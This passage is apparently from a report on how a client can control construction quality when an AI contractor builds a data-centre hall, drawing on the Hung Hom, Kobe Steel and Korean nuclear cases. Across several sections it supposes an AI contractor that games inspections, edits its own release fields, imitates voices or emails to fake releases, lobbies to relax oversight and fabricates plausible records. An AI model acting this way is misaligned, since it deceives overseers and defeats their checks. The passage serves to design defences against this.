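| Couplers as strong as the bars | Each bar enters the sleeve by at least 40 mm | An inspector marks the bar before assembly and measures from the mark before the pour |
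| Sound concrete | Every sample reaches 40 newtons per square millimetre at 28 days | A laboratory crushes samples that the client's tester took |
| Secure wall panels | Each panel has all four bolts, of the specified grade, tightened to at least 200 newton-metres | An inspector uses the client's own calibrated wrench before the finishes go on |
| Cooling that survives a breakdown | With one chiller off and the hall at full heat, air entering the servers stays below 27°C for four hours | Test heaters stand in for the servers, and the client reads its own thermometers |

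Acceptance criteria need careful wording, because software that optimises a design will push it to whatever limit the client sets. If a criterion requires an average of 50 millimetres of concrete over the steel, a wall with 80 millimetres on one side and 20 on the other meets it. The criterion should instead set a minimum for every reading. It should also state what happens when a reading is within the instrument's margin of error of the limit.

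The client also has to rank the items. How much checking an item gets should depend on the consequences of its failure, and when it is checked should depend on how soon it will be covered up. Combining the two into a single score would muddle them. A coupler at the foot of a main column and one at the edge of a floor slab are both hidden once the concrete is poured, but only the first could bring down part of the roof if it failed. The design checker has just worked out the forces and can mark which of the 2,000 couplers matter most. Bolts behind the wall finishes come next, since a falling panel can kill someone, but the inspector has longer to reach them. A control system fault can stop the whole hall, but the system is never covered up, so its tests can wait until the cooling plant is running. The client will have to repeat them whenever the software changes.

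Eurocode, the European structural design standards, similarly sorts buildings into three consequence classes and recommends that a different organisation check designs in the highest class.

How serious a failure is can depend on what the failed item protects. At Hung Hom station in Hong Kong, engineers argued over low concrete walls beside tracks where trains park. The walls are there to stop a derailed train from hitting columns that hold up the station above, so a weak wall could be a serious problem even though trains move slowly there and passengers have no access.

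### Controlling changes after approval

Those walls were in doubt because the contractor, Leighton, had changed the design. The original drawings for the tunnels and sidings at Hung Hom called for lapped bars at many joints, where two bars lie side by side for a set length and the concrete passes the force between them. The bars that stuck out for later laps were blocking vehicles, so Leighton switched to couplers. Hartmann and Hansford (2020), in *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works*, found that neither Leighton nor MTRCL, the railway company managing the project, had asked the government for permission. Both argued that the switch was a "minor change" and needed none.

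They had a point structurally, since a properly fitted coupler does the same job as a proper lap. But the change made the joints harder to inspect, because an inspector can measure a lap with a tape, while a coupler hides how far the bar has gone in. If the government had known, it would probably have required a supervision plan, or at least a checklist and a log of each coupler. Leighton's records gave only "indicative locations".

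Without full records, the engineers who later assessed these structures assumed that the joints had lost 35% of their strength. They took that figure from a slab elsewhere in the station and did not open up any of the areas where they applied it. Most of the structures had enough spare strength to pass anyway. Parts of the walls by the sidings did not, and the authorities decided to strengthen them, although three of the four expert engineers at the inquiry thought those parts were already safe.

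MTRCL's design managers learned late of two other changes at Hung Hom. In 2013, Leighton and a subcontractor proposed leaving out some bars at the top of an underground wall to make room for a concreting pipe. MTRCL's construction team agreed, but its design managers didn't find out for about 18 months. The design firm Atkins had one team working for MTRCL and another for Leighton, and both knew about the change. In 2015, Atkins replaced one proposal for fixing the problem with another but left the old one in a report. The construction team and Leighton used the old one on 66 of 76 wall panels, and the design managers didn't learn of it until 2018. Hartmann and Hansford concluded that neither change had made the station unsafe.

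People made these changes over months, but an AI design agent could make a comparable one in minutes and revise it within hours. The client can't slow the agent down, but it can control which version the robots build. Before work starts, the client and the checker should release one numbered version of the drawings, calculations, acceptance criteria and inspection plan together. The client keeps its own copy and a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a file. The agent may keep revising the design, but machines and subcontractors may work only from the released version. Inspectors carry the client's copy and don't rely on the version shown on the contractor's tablet.

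Each change request should give the reason, the contractor's revised calculations, any changes to the acceptance criteria, and the parts already built to the old version. It should also state whether the new detail is harder to inspect than the old one, which nobody asked in time at Hung Hom. The contractor should have no say in which changes count as minor. The client can write a short closed list of minor changes in advance, such as paint colours and light switch positions. Changes to structural members, connections, materials, loads or control software always go to the checker.

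A person has to review these requests, and Samsami argues that human review means little unless the client puts a number on its review capacity and compares that with the volume of output. If the hall's checker can properly review five changes a day and the agent submits 30, the backlog grows by 25 a day and reaches 250 after ten working days. By then the checker will be under pressure to approve changes without proper review. A contract can prevent this by capping submissions at five a day and making the contractor pay for time spent waiting for review, which gives it a reason to submit only the changes it needs.

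Small changes also add up. If ten releases each add 20 kN to the load on the same pile, the total increase is 200 kN, but a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one might approve them all. The checker should therefore compare the accumulated changes with the original design at regular intervals. An update to the AI model or the structural software should also count as a design change, even if the drawings stay the same. Before using the new version to design anything for the hall, the contractor should use it to rerun a few calculations that the checker has already approved, and the checker should compare the results.

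## Setting and enforcing hold points

Once the client has released a design, it has to check the work against that design at hold points, before the work is covered. Making the contractor stop costs money, and inspectors don't like being the reason a site is idle. Inspectors' wish to be helpful caused a lot of damage at Hung Hom station.

### From notice to release

Under the rules of South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, the contractor sends the client a weekly schedule of the inspections due over the next fortnight. When the work reaches a hold point, the contractor must inspect it and decide whether it meets the contract before giving notice. The notice period is normally one business day plus reasonable travel time. If the work isn't ready, or the contractor hasn't handed over the information showing that it complies, the notice doesn't count and the contractor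 must give it again. Without this rule, a contractor could skip its own quality control and let the client's inspector find the faults.

At the notified time, the client has to attend and either release the hold point or explain why it can't and what might allow release. The inspection form records the place, date and time, the inspector's name, the outcome and any conditions that could have affected it. If the client refuses release, the contractor corrects the work and gives notice again, and the procedure repeats. The contractor remains responsible for the work after release and is liable for any defect the inspector missed.

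Suppose that before pour 7 of the hall, the inspector finds that three of the 100 couplers have bars that don't go in far enough. The AI contractor tightens those three within minutes and asks for another inspection. Because one program tightened all 100, the inspector should ask what went wrong and remeasure many of the other 97, including some that passed, even though rechecking the three might be enough with a human crew.

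If nobody attends a witness point, the South Australian rules let the contractor continue at its own risk once the notice period ends. The contractor must record evidence that the work complies, but the only evidence then comes from the contractor itself.

### The three-phase system

By the time an inspector rejects work at a hold point, the contractor has already paid for it. *Module 6* of a US Army Corps of Engineers training course for contractors teaches a system meant to prevent bad work instead. The system divides a project into "definable features of work", such as the masonry walls or the storm drains, and controls each one in three phases.

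In the preparatory phase, before work on the feature starts, the contractor's quality manager reviews the specification and drawings with the foreman, confirms that the materials have passed their tests, and checks that the earlier work is complete. In the initial phase, they watch the first stretch of work and agree on the standard that the rest must meet. The follow-up phase consists of daily checks against that standard until the feature is finished.

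The American military's template for contract clauses on quality control, WBDG's *UFGS 01 45 00* (2023), requires the contractor to give the government two business days' notice of the preparatory and initial phases. The contractor must also record exactly where the initial phase took place, so that anyone can compare later work with the agreed sample.

The contractor's own people run all three phases, so this is quality control. The government's independent approval comes between tasks. The WBDG template contains the instruction "Do not build upon nor conceal non-conforming work." A follow-on task can't go past its preparatory meeting until the quality manager has cleared every listed defect and the government's contracting officer has agreed.

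Most of this would suit an AI contractor well. The initial phase can catch a repeated fault with little inspection, because a wrong torque setting will show in the first ten couplers as clearly as in the last ten. The Corps repeats the phase for every new crew. For the hall, any new robot, AI model version or control program should count as a new crew, even if the machines look the same as the day before.

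The template doesn't require the contractor to report a defect that it finds and corrects on the same day. This clause should be changed to make an AI contractor report every correction, since the extra paperwork takes it almost no effort. The exemption is sensible when a carpenter rehangs a door, but a fleet of robots could correct 300 bad couplers in a day and report none, and the client would never learn that the process was failing.

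The initial phase is also limited as evidence, because the contractor knows that someone is watching. Good work in this phase shows that the robots can do the job properly, but inspectors need later checks at places the contractor can't predict to find out whether they keep doing so.

### Where to put the stops

The client should place a hold point where work is about to be covered, would be costly to undo, or carries the building's load. A drainage pipe under the ground floor carries no load, but it needs a hold point because fixing a leak later could mean breaking up the floor. Ceiling tiles meet none of these conditions and can wait for the final inspection.

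Work built in layers needs a hold point for each layer. A thick floor slab has one mat of bars near the bottom and another near the top, and an inspector who arrives when both are in place has to look down through the upper mat to see the lower one. In the hypothetical hall, each pour therefore needs two hold points, one for the lower bars and one for everything else just before the concrete goes in.

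Hold points are difficult for piles because the hole can collapse or fill with water while it stands open. Waiting a day for an inspector might damage the pile, so the client needs an inspector on site for as long as piling lasts.

Under these rules, the hall has about 165 holds: 120 for piles, 40 for pours, four for panel fixings (one for each side of the building) and one for the control system, with another whenever its software changes. Adding 300 more for paint and door handles would be a mistake, because inspectors who spend their days releasing trivial work will start to treat every release as trivial.

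### Hung Hom

Leighton built the extension of Hung Hom station for MTRCL as part of a new rail link that the Hong Kong government commissioned in 2012. The core of the extension is an underground concrete box with two horizontal slabs between vertical walls, and couplers join many of its reinforcing bars. In May 2018, about 18 months after Leighton had finished the box, reports circulated that workers had cut the threads off bars. The government appointed a commission of inquiry that July. The commission's final report, by Hartmann and Hansford, found that workers had cut no more than 2% to 3% of the threaded bars. Sometimes they had run out of bars with short threads and cut down bars with long threads instead.

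By then the inquiry had found a wider problem with the inspections. When MTRCL opened up parts of the slabs, it found faulty coupler connections, probably caused by poor workmanship, particularly in the bottom layers of bars, where bad work is hard to spot during an inspection. A subcontractor had warned about the steel while the job was still under way, but nobody properly investigated the warning.

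Leighton's contract required two hold-point inspections before each pour. Engineers from Leighton and MTRCL were to check the steel once the fixers had finished, and Leighton's supervisors and MTRCL's inspectors were to do a final check just before the pour. For each inspection, Leighton had to submit a Request for Inspection, Survey and Check (RISC) form, which both sides signed if the work passed.

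In the north approach tunnels, 43 of the 64 forms for reinforcement and 46 of the 59 for the final check were missing. Across both approach tunnels and the train sidings, slightly more than half of the forms were missing (764 of 1,479). Many of the remaining forms were irregular.

Nobody had decided to abolish the system. One Leighton engineer told the inquiry that the forms needed a three-colour photocopier and were hard to correct. Leighton's engineers began to message their MTRCL counterparts on WhatsApp when work was ready. MTRCL's staff wanted to be collaborative and not delay the job, so they inspected the work on the understanding that the form would follow. Often it never did. At other times Leighton submitted a large batch of forms long afterwards, and MTRCL's staff had to complete them from sketchy notes and photographs. The government's monitoring consultant didn't audit the forms.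 It said this wasn't its job, but the government disagreed.

Hartmann and Hansford accepted that the process was cumbersome, but they did not accept that people had been too busy to follow it. They blamed poor management for letting "a form of contempt for the process" develop.

A missing form doesn't prove that nobody inspected the work. Photographs, site diaries and WhatsApp messages provided evidence of nearly all the essential inspections in the approach tunnels, though not in the sidings. Hartmann and Hansford called these records second-best evidence, which seems fair, since a "ready for inspection" message doesn't record what the inspector measured.

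Some inspections also failed to catch obvious faults. Where Leighton's tunnels met another contractor's, the couplers already in place had tapered threads, which didn't fit the parallel threads on Leighton's bars. Leighton had ordered the wrong parts after a miscommunication. The crew concreted the joints anyway. Water then leaked through one of them, attempts to seal it failed, and when Leighton broke out the concrete, it found bars that weren't properly connected. An inspection before the pour should have caught this, because a bar that can't screw into its sleeve is one of the easiest coupler faults to see.

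Supervision and paperwork can combine in four ways.

| | A form exists | No form exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervision happened** | The client has a true record | Someone checked the work, but the client can't easily prove it |
| **Supervision did not happen** | The client has a false record that looks like a true one | Nobody checked the work, and the gap in the file is a warning |

The bottom left cell, a signed form for an inspection that never took place, is the most dangerous because the client has no reason to ask the questions that a missing form would prompt. The inquiry also heard that people had put together records after the event, including a backdated checklist.

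People at Hung Hom left inspection forms incomplete because filling them in was tedious, and those gaps were the main reason MTRCL went back to establish what Leighton had built in the tunnels and sidings. An AI agent can complete 1,479 forms in an afternoon, with plausible times and comments in each, so a full set of forms from an AI contractor is weak evidence that anyone looked at the steel. The client's inspector should write the inspection record, include measurements as well as a signature, and send it straight to the client.

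The commission was eventually satisfied that the station would be safe once strengthening work was complete, and three of its four independent engineers thought it was safe already. So the station probably wasn't dangerous, but because inspections were missing, Hong Kong could only establish that through years of investigation and by breaking open a good deal of concrete.

### The walls in Edinburgh

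In January 2016, a storm brought down the outer brick wall of Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh. About nine tonnes of masonry fell where children could easily have been standing an hour or so later, according to the inquiry report, as quoted in the trade magazine Construction Management.

The wall had two layers, or leaves, separated by a cavity. Metal wall ties across the cavity hold the outer leaf to the inner one so that the wind can't pull it away. The inquiry, led by the architect John Cole, found too few ties, ties of the wrong type, and cavities of uneven width. It identified the primary cause as the builders' failure to embed the ties at least 50 millimetres into the mortar, particularly in the outer leaf.

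Uneven cavities can cause shallow ties. Suppose a 200-millimetre tie is meant to span a 100-millimetre cavity, with 50 millimetres embedded in each leaf. If the inner leaf is 20 millimetres out of position and the cavity grows to 120, a tie with 50 millimetres in the inner leaf has only 30 left for the outer one. The bricklayer then covers the end of the tie with the next row of bricks, so the finished wall shows no sign of the problem.

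Similar defects were found in a significant number of other recent Scottish schools, according to the Scottish Government's *Building standards compliance and enforcement review*. These buildings had not had adequate independent inspection while their walls were being built. Cole recommended independent scrutiny and the appointment of clerks of works, who are site-based inspectors acting for the client. Two senior clerks of works told the inquiry that bricklaying was still a constant problem and needed continual inspection. Both partly blamed the common practice of paying bricklayers by the number of bricks laid or the area of wall completed in a day, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *The Cole Report blames poor workmanship for defects in Edinburgh schools* (2017).

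The company that runs a robot may be paid by the brick, and a developer could easily tune the robot's software to maximize walls completed per hour. This would make the ties worse in the same way. Training that rewards an AI model for appearing to finish its work creates a similar incentive to report unfinished work as complete.

The Edinburgh case also complicates the rule for placing hold points, because a cavity wall is covered gradually, with each row of bricks hiding some ties. Since a single hold at the end would come too late and a hold after every row would be impractical, a workable compromise is to build the wall in stages of perhaps a metre and inspect each stage while the inspector can still see down into the cavity. The client should also make unannounced visits to watch the ties go in, since even an open cavity doesn't show how deep a tie sits in the mortar.

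### Releases that the contractor can't issue

The contract at Hung Hom required work to stop at hold points, but nothing on the site prevented concrete from being delivered without a signed form. MTRCL has since moved its forms to an online platform, which should fix the photocopier problem but won't by itself prevent concrete from being pumped before a form is signed.

This gap is more serious with an AI contractor. If the release is a field in the contractor's own software, the system that the hold point is meant to stop may also be able to edit the field. An agent could also proceed by mistake, for example by reading "inspected" as "released" or by applying the release for pour 6 to pour 7. The client should therefore control something physical that the next step requires.

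| Stage of the hypothetical hall | What the inspector checks | What the client withholds until release |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 120 piles | Depth and cleanness of the hole; the steel cage | The concrete for that pile |
| Lower bars in each pour | Bar sizes and spacing; depth of bars in couplers | The key that lets robots place the upper bars |
| Everything else before each of the 20 pours | Upper bars and couplers; distance from steel to surface; debris | The concrete for that pour |
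| Panel fixings, one side of the hall at a time | Number, grade and tightness of bolts | The wallboards that will hide the bolts |
| Control system | Cooling, power and door tests on the released software version | The switch that connects it to live equipment |

For a concrete pour, the client signs its own agreement with the supplier that no truck leaves the plant without a release from the client's inspector. The supplier confirms each release by calling the inspector on a number the client provided, because an AI system can write a convincing email and imitate a voice. The release names the pour and the design version and expires after a few hours. The inspector should stay until the concrete covers the steel, since a machine can knock a bar out of place after the check.

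If an AI contractor mixes concrete on site, the client can't stop a pour by holding back a supplier's trucks and would have to lock the pump instead. Factories use a similar method for safety, where a maintenance worker hangs a personal padlock on a machine's power switch and nobody can start the machine until that worker removes it. On the hall project, the inspector could hold the only key to a switch that cuts drive power to the robots in one area. A permission in the robots' software would be more convenient, but the contractor's agents might be able to change it.

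The lock should prevent a step from starting but not interrupt one already under way. If the power goes off halfway through a concrete pour, the first half hardens before the second arrives, leaving a weak joint between them. Pumps that keep water out of an excavation also have to keep running, regardless of who holds the key to the lock.

A contractor could still get around these controls by ordering concrete from another supplier or bringing in a second pump. The client's gatekeeper can catch the obvious cases by checking the number of trucks against the releases. With the physical block, bypassing a hold at least takes several deliberate, visible actions instead of one changed database entry.

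### What waiting costs

Suppose each of the hall's 20 pours has to follow the one before, and each waits 24 hours for an inspector. The total delay is

20 × 24 = 480 hours, or 20 days.

If an inspector based on the site answers within two hours, it is

20 × 2 = 40 hours, or less than two days.

The difference matters more once the lower bars have their own hold. Forty holds mean 40 days of waiting at the slow rate and a little over three at the fast one. If a quarter of the inspections fail once and need a second visit, the slow arrangement adds another ten days and the fast one adds 20 hours. These are worst cases, because robots waiting in one part of the hall can often work in another.

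If the notice period written for human builders is one business day, the wait is 24 hours on a Tuesday but can be three days when an AI contractor finishes fixing steel on Friday evening. Responding to inspection requests within two hours at any time takes at least five inspectors working 40 hours a week each, to cover all 168 hours and allow for holidays and illness. A client that can't afford this could restrict pours to its inspectors' working hours and have the robots do other work at night.

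The contractor can help by predicting when the work will be ready for inspection. An AI contractor should be good at this, since it plans every movement of its machines, and a reliable forecast lets the inspector arrive as the last bar goes in. The contractor should be charged if it repeatedly calls inspectors too early, or they will waste their shifts on unfinished steel.

### Holds in law

Britain has given hold points the force of law for some buildings, but the inspecting body can't keep up. After the Grenfell Tower fire, the Building Safety Act 2022 set up a regulator and "gateways" for higher-risk buildings, mainly tall residential blocks and hospitals. Construction can't begin until the regulator approves the design at gateway 2, according to the law firm Howard Kennedy's *The BSR unacceptable delays or are matters improving*. Gateway 3 comes at the end of construction, before people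 move in. The scheme would not cover a data-centre hall.

Gateway 2 was very slow at first, and developers complained. Sims (2026) wrote in August, in *“Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%” reports Building Safety Regulator*, that median approval times had fallen from 43 weeks to 22 in a year. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives a median of 20 weeks for new buildings and conversions in the 12 weeks to 1 November. Repairs to existing buildings took 32 weeks, partly because the regulator was clearing old cases. At gateway 3, the median approval took 21 weeks, and the regulator returned 11 of 42 applications as invalid for faults such as missing safety documents. No new building that had passed gateway 2 had yet reached gateway 3.

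Twenty weeks is seven times as long as the hall's 20 slow inspections combined. Applicants are responsible for some of that time, since the Building Safety Regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones. The regulator also faced a rush before a new levy on 1 October, as monthly applications for higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September.

The regulator got faster by changing how it handled applications, while approval remained compulsory. A private client under the same pressure has an easier option. It can turn its hold points into witness points, which improves the schedule immediately without breaching the contract.

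### Pressure to downgrade

An AI contractor could make a persuasive case for relaxing hold points. After ten concrete pours passed inspection, it could send the client the results, an estimate of the days lost to waiting and a draft amendment to the inspection plan. It could repeat the request every day. Part of the case would be sound, since an inspector who has found nothing wrong in ten pours might be more useful elsewhere. But the client would see the same results if the contractor worked carefully only when it expected an inspection.

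A client could adapt the rule for test frequencies in South Australia's specification. Under that rule, a contractor that shows consistent results may propose fewer tests, but ordinarily no fewer than half the specified minimum. The proposal is a hold point, so the frequency stays the same until the client agrees. If a defect then appears in that kind of work, the full frequency applies again.

The client can do better at hold points by keeping every stop but inspecting only some of them. The contractor still halts, gives notice and waits. The client then either sends an inspector or releases the work uninspected, without telling the contractor in advance which it will do. Releasing the work takes only a phone call, so this saves nearly as much time as a witness point, and the contractor has to prepare every stage as if an inspector were coming. The release should state that nobody inspected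 the work, because otherwise the client's own records will be false.

The client shouldn't skip visits for piles, main columns or any other buried work that holds up the building. For other work, the design checker should decide whether to skip a visit, because the checker knows what load each part carries and isn't under pressure to keep concrete deliveries moving.

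## Verifying materials and factory-made parts

An inspector at a hold point can count the steel bars in a pour and measure the gaps between them, but cannot tell by looking whether the steel is strong enough. Looking at wet concrete reveals little more about its quality, and a factory-made wall panel arrives with its steel already hidden. Clients have traditionally relied on certificates for these materials and parts.

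### What a certificate claims

A steelmaker usually supplies a mill certificate with its reinforcing bars. The certificate lists the heat number, which identifies the furnace load the bars came from, the steel's chemical composition, its measured strength and the standard it is supposed to meet. For other products, such as fire-resistant cable, the supplier may provide a test certificate from a laboratory.

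A client who relies on either document must assume that the tested piece came from the stated batch, that the laboratory reported its measurements honestly, and that the delivered material belongs to that batch. The laboratory can vouch only for its own measurements. For example, the testing company SGS (2022) notes on a report for an electronics component that the results "refer only to the sample(s)".

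The European standard EN 10204 distinguishes certificates by who signs them. The manufacturer's own inspector, who is supposed to be independent of the production department, signs a type 3.1 certificate. A type 3.2 certificate also needs the signature of an outside inspector, such as one acting for the buyer. Type 3.1 is more common, so even a genuine certificate is usually the manufacturer's report on its own goods.

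### Genuine certificates with false results

In October 2017, Kobe Steel (2017), Japan's third-biggest steelmaker, announced that staff had rewritten data on inspection certificates. The certificates covered about 19,300 tons of aluminium, 2,200 tons of copper and 19,400 castings and forgings, all shipped within one year. Kobe Steel (2018) counted 525 affected customers, plus 163 more whose cases emerged during an outside investigation. Some staff had changed failing results, and some had made up results for products that nobody had measured.

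The misconduct dated back to the 1970s, and more than 40 managers had known about it, according to Insurance Journal (2018). The Japan Times (2019) reported that a court fined the company ¥100 million, then about $900,000, over some 300 false certificates from three plants.

Kobe Steel uncovered its falsified test reports itself, after a subsidiary's breach of Japan's industrial standards law in 2016 led to stricter audits. The company's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017) describes how it compared test reports with the raw test data. Staff at one plant interfered with this check, and the company handed the investigation to outside lawyers. A client can make the same comparison if its purchase contract gives it the right to see the testing machine's raw data for any batch it names.

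Some of the false certificates came from plants that had adopted internal limits stricter than their customers' and refused to ship anything that failed them. When products couldn't meet those limits, staff falsified the results instead of asking for the limits to be relaxed. A client that writes needlessly tight acceptance criteria may create the same temptation.

Kobe Steel said in its first announcement that it had found no specific safety problem. Aluminium from an American factory may have done much more damage. Employees of Sapa Profiles in Oregon falsified thousands of test certificates for hundreds of customers over 19 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*. From about 1996, a plant manager led a scheme to alter failing test results by hand. From about 2002, a laboratory supervisor led a second scheme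 to alter them in the company's computer system, and told staff to run the testing machines too fast and cut samples incorrectly. Employees' bonuses depended partly on production. The supervisor went to prison for three years.

Some of the aluminium was used in the Taurus XL rocket, in a joint meant to break so that the cover over the satellite could fall away. The cover stayed on in 2009 and 2011, and NASA lost two satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and Glory, at a cost of more than $700 million. After a multiyear investigation, NASA's engineers blamed the aluminium. Sapa disputes this, and the settlement did not decide who was right. NASA does some testing of its own but says it can't retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them.

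Afterwards, Sapa automated its tensile tests and Kobe Steel planned to automate the recording of its results. Automation removes the clerk who could type in a false passing result, but Sapa's second scheme was already carried out on a computer. If an AI contractor's software runs the testing machine, the client still needs to know which people and software can edit the results.

### Forged certificates and well-placed samples

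In November 2012, South Korea's state-owned Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power told the government that eight suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates for 7,682 reactor parts delivered since 2003, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*. The company shut down two reactors to replace parts, although none of the parts was reported to be critical to safety.

The control cables that came under suspicion the next year were critical because they carry signals to the control room in an accident. A tip-off in April 2013 started an investigation, according to World Nuclear News' *Korean reactors cleared for restart*, and the regulator stopped the affected reactors until KHNP had replaced the cables. Cables at two more reactors, still under construction, then failed flame tests and tests for accident conditions. World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori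 start ups* reported that replacing them would probably delay those reactors by another year.

WISE International (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, published an account of how bad cable got good test reports. The manufacturer chose the testing firm, which passed the accident test on to a Canadian laboratory. One of the first six samples passed. Two of the next six passed, but nobody had first exposed those two to radiation, which the test required. KHNP then told an engineering company to make the results acceptable, and the Korean firms altered the reports. If this is right, the laboratory did its job and the client's own staff helped to hide the result.

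Officials later checked test documents for 28 reactors, including some under construction. They found 277 forgeries among 22,000 documents for 20 of the reactors and 2,010 among 218,000 for the other eight, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. That is about 1% in each group, so anyone who spot-checked a handful of documents would probably have found no forgeries. Prosecutors indicted 100 people, including a former chief executive of KHNP.

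Counterfeit parts still reached KHNP more than a decade later. In October 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit* reported 718 fake bearings at four nuclear plants, a quarter of the bearings in the highest safety grade. KHNP had checked little beyond dimensions or materials. The fakes were discovered because equipment was running at abnormal temperatures.

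The following month, a fire at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong housing estate under renovation, killed more than 150 people. Scaffolding netting helped the fire spread. Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission said that cheaper, substandard netting had replaced some of the original after a summer typhoon. The Oman Observer's *Hong Kong contractors used unsafe netting* (2025) reported that the netting at the base of the scaffolding, where inspectors usually take samples, met the standard. The Standard's *Netting samples at Wang Fuk Court fail fire retardant tests* reported that the suspects had bought 2,300 rolls at HK$54 each. That is about HK$124,000 (US$16,000) for eight buildings.

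Officials' first netting samples passed. They then collected 20 more, including some from places that only firefighters could reach, and seven failed, RTHK (2025) reported. The Labour Department also hadn't noticed that the certificates it received from the main contractor in the month of the fire were old, according to RTHK's *Officials 'failed to spot Wang Fuk netting mismatch'* (2026). A Housing Bureau surveyor told the public inquiry that the bureau had relied on certificates to judge the netting, and admitted learning later that the certificate was fake, according to TVB News' *Wang Fuk Court hearing revealed Housing Bureau failed to follow up* (2026). Even a genuine certificate for the original netting would not have covered the replacement, so a client should treat every replacement as a new delivery.

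### From the truck to the laboratory

Suppose a truck brings 25-millimetre bars for pour 7 of the hypothetical hall. The client's agent picks the bars to sample after the truck has unloaded, and must be able to take them from the bottom of the stack as well as the top. A robot may cut the samples while the agent watches. The agent then marks each sample with a code and seals it in a bag with a numbered tag that breaks if anyone opens the bag.

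From that moment, a chain-of-custody form records who is holding the sample. The agent, the driver and the laboratory's receiving clerk each sign it and write down the time. The agent sends the seal number to the laboratory separately, and the laboratory refuses any bag whose seal is broken or has a different number.

The client chooses and pays the laboratory, which sends its results straight to the client. The request doesn't need to name the supplier. The agent also keeps a second sealed piece of each bar, so a different laboratory can settle a dispute. Laboratories need checks too, because they can invent results. Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants* reports that state-designated certifiers in South Korea did this.

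Until the results arrive, the bars stay in a yard to which only the client has the key.

### What the main tests measure

In a tensile test, a machine slowly stretches a piece of steel until it breaks and records the force throughout. A 25-millimetre bar has a cross-section of about 491 square millimetres. If the steel should withstand 500 newtons per square millimetre before it stretches permanently, the bar has to hold

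491 × 500 ≈ 245,000 newtons, or 245 kN.

A bar that gives way at 220 kN has a strength of only 448 newtons per square millimetre and fails the test. The laboratory also measures how far the bar stretches before it snaps, because steel that doesn't stretch breaks without warning. The laboratory should report the speed of the machine, since steel pulled quickly appears stronger. The useful test for couplers is to pull a whole joint, with a bar screwed into each end.

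The agent doesn't need a laboratory to find bars that are too thin. A metre of 25-millimetre bar weighs about 3.85 kilograms, which the agent can check with a kitchen scale and a tape measure.

A handheld X-ray fluorescence analyser identifies alloys by firing X-rays at the metal. The atoms then emit X-rays whose energies depend on the element, and within seconds the analyser shows how much of each element is present. It could be used to check the bolts on the hall's panels if the design calls for 316 stainless steel, which contains 2% to 3% molybdenum to resist corrosion by salt. The cheaper grade 304 looks the same but contains little or no molybdenum.

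The method measures only the surface and can't detect carbon, which strongly affects the strength of ordinary steel. It also can't detect poor heat treatment. Sapa's aluminium, which had strength problems, might well have passed because it may have contained all the right elements.

For concrete, a tester fills cylindrical moulds as the mix leaves the truck or pump, keeps them damp at a steady temperature, and crushes the cylinders after 28 days. Crushing a few after seven days gives an early warning of low strength. A cylinder 150 millimetres across has an end area of about 17,670 square millimetres, so it must carry about 707 kN to reach the hall's limit of 40 newtons per square millimetre. Testers in Hong Kong and Britain crush cubes instead, and the same concrete measures roughly a quarter stronger as a cube, so the acceptance criterion has to specify the shape.

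Cylinders represent the concrete that went into the moulds. If the contractor adds water after sampling, or leaves air trapped around the bars, the wall can be weak even though every cylinder passes. The client has to examine the wall to find that out.

### The untested steel at Hung Hom

A testing rule can also fail because nobody keeps track of deliveries. At Hung Hom, the government required an accredited laboratory to test all the reinforcing steel that reached the site, in addition to the mill's own tests. Hartmann and Hansford found that about 4,000 of nearly 58,000 tonnes, or 7%, went untested. Paint marks were supposed to show each bar's status, but the paint often came off and not everyone may have understood the colours. Untested bars often lay close to the work, where a crew might pick them up. The root cause was poor communication between Leighton and MTRCL, which made it hard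 for MTRCL's inspectors to know which batches still needed a test.

Hartmann and Hansford were satisfied with the steel anyway, because every bar the laboratory tested had passed and all the deliveries had satisfactory mill certificates. The engineers who assessed the tunnels and sidings were more cautious and reduced the assumed strength of untested bars by 4% for bars at least 16 millimetres thick and by 13% for bars of 12 millimetres or less. These reductions did not make any strengthening necessary in the north approach tunnels or the sidings.

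The tested 93% of the bars are a reasonable guide to the untested 7% if the 7% were missed by accident, as seems to have happened at Hung Hom. This reasoning fails if the contractor can influence which deliveries are missed. An AI contractor that schedules both the trucks and the laboratory visits could have that influence, perhaps without anyone intending it, if it sends late deliveries straight to the robots to save time. This is the main reason for the client to hold the key to the yard.

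### Inspecting the 40 panels at the factory

The inspector has to check the hall's wall panels at the factory before the concrete is poured, because afterwards the client can only check inside a panel by scanning it or breaking it. Soviet builders hid listening devices in precast parts of the American embassy in Moscow, but bad workmanship is a more likely problem for a data centre. An AI contractor may also own the factory, in which case the panel, its test results and its certificate all come from the same company.

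Suppose the factory casts four panels a day, so the job takes ten working days. Each panel gets a hold point before casting, which adds 40 hold points to the 165 or so on site. The inspector measures the empty mould, then the size and spacing of the bars and their distance from the mould's face. The sockets for the four bolts need particular care, because if the anchor behind a socket is too short, nobody will notice until the panel comes loose. A socket in the wrong place will be found on site when the bolt doesn't fit.

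The inspector then approves the pour, watches it and takes test cylinders. A numbered radio tag goes into the concrete, deep enough that removing it would leave a scar. After the panel has hardened, the inspector photographs a marked patch of its face, where the pattern of tiny air holes identifies the panel like a fingerprint.

Weighing the panel is a cheap extra check that can catch a hollow panel but not one that is short of steel. A panel measuring 6 by 3 metres and 0.2 metres thick contains 3.6 cubic metres of material and weighs about 9,000 kilograms. If foam replaced 0.3 cubic metres of concrete, the panel would be about 700 kilograms too light, which a crane scale would easily show. If the factory left out 150 kilograms of steel and concrete filled the space, the panel would be only about 100 kilograms lighter, and making it two millimetres thicker would add nearly all of that back.

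When a panel reaches the site, another inspector compares its tag, surface and weight with the factory records before the crane lifts it. If they don't match, the panel goes back.

Ten days at a factory is a lot of an inspector's time, so the client can skip some visits without saying in advance which ones, as it can at the less critical hold points on site. Bought-in machinery, such as the hall's cooling pumps, needs a test run under load, because the Korean bearings passed checks of their size or material but then ran at the wrong temperature.

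### When an AI agent does the buying

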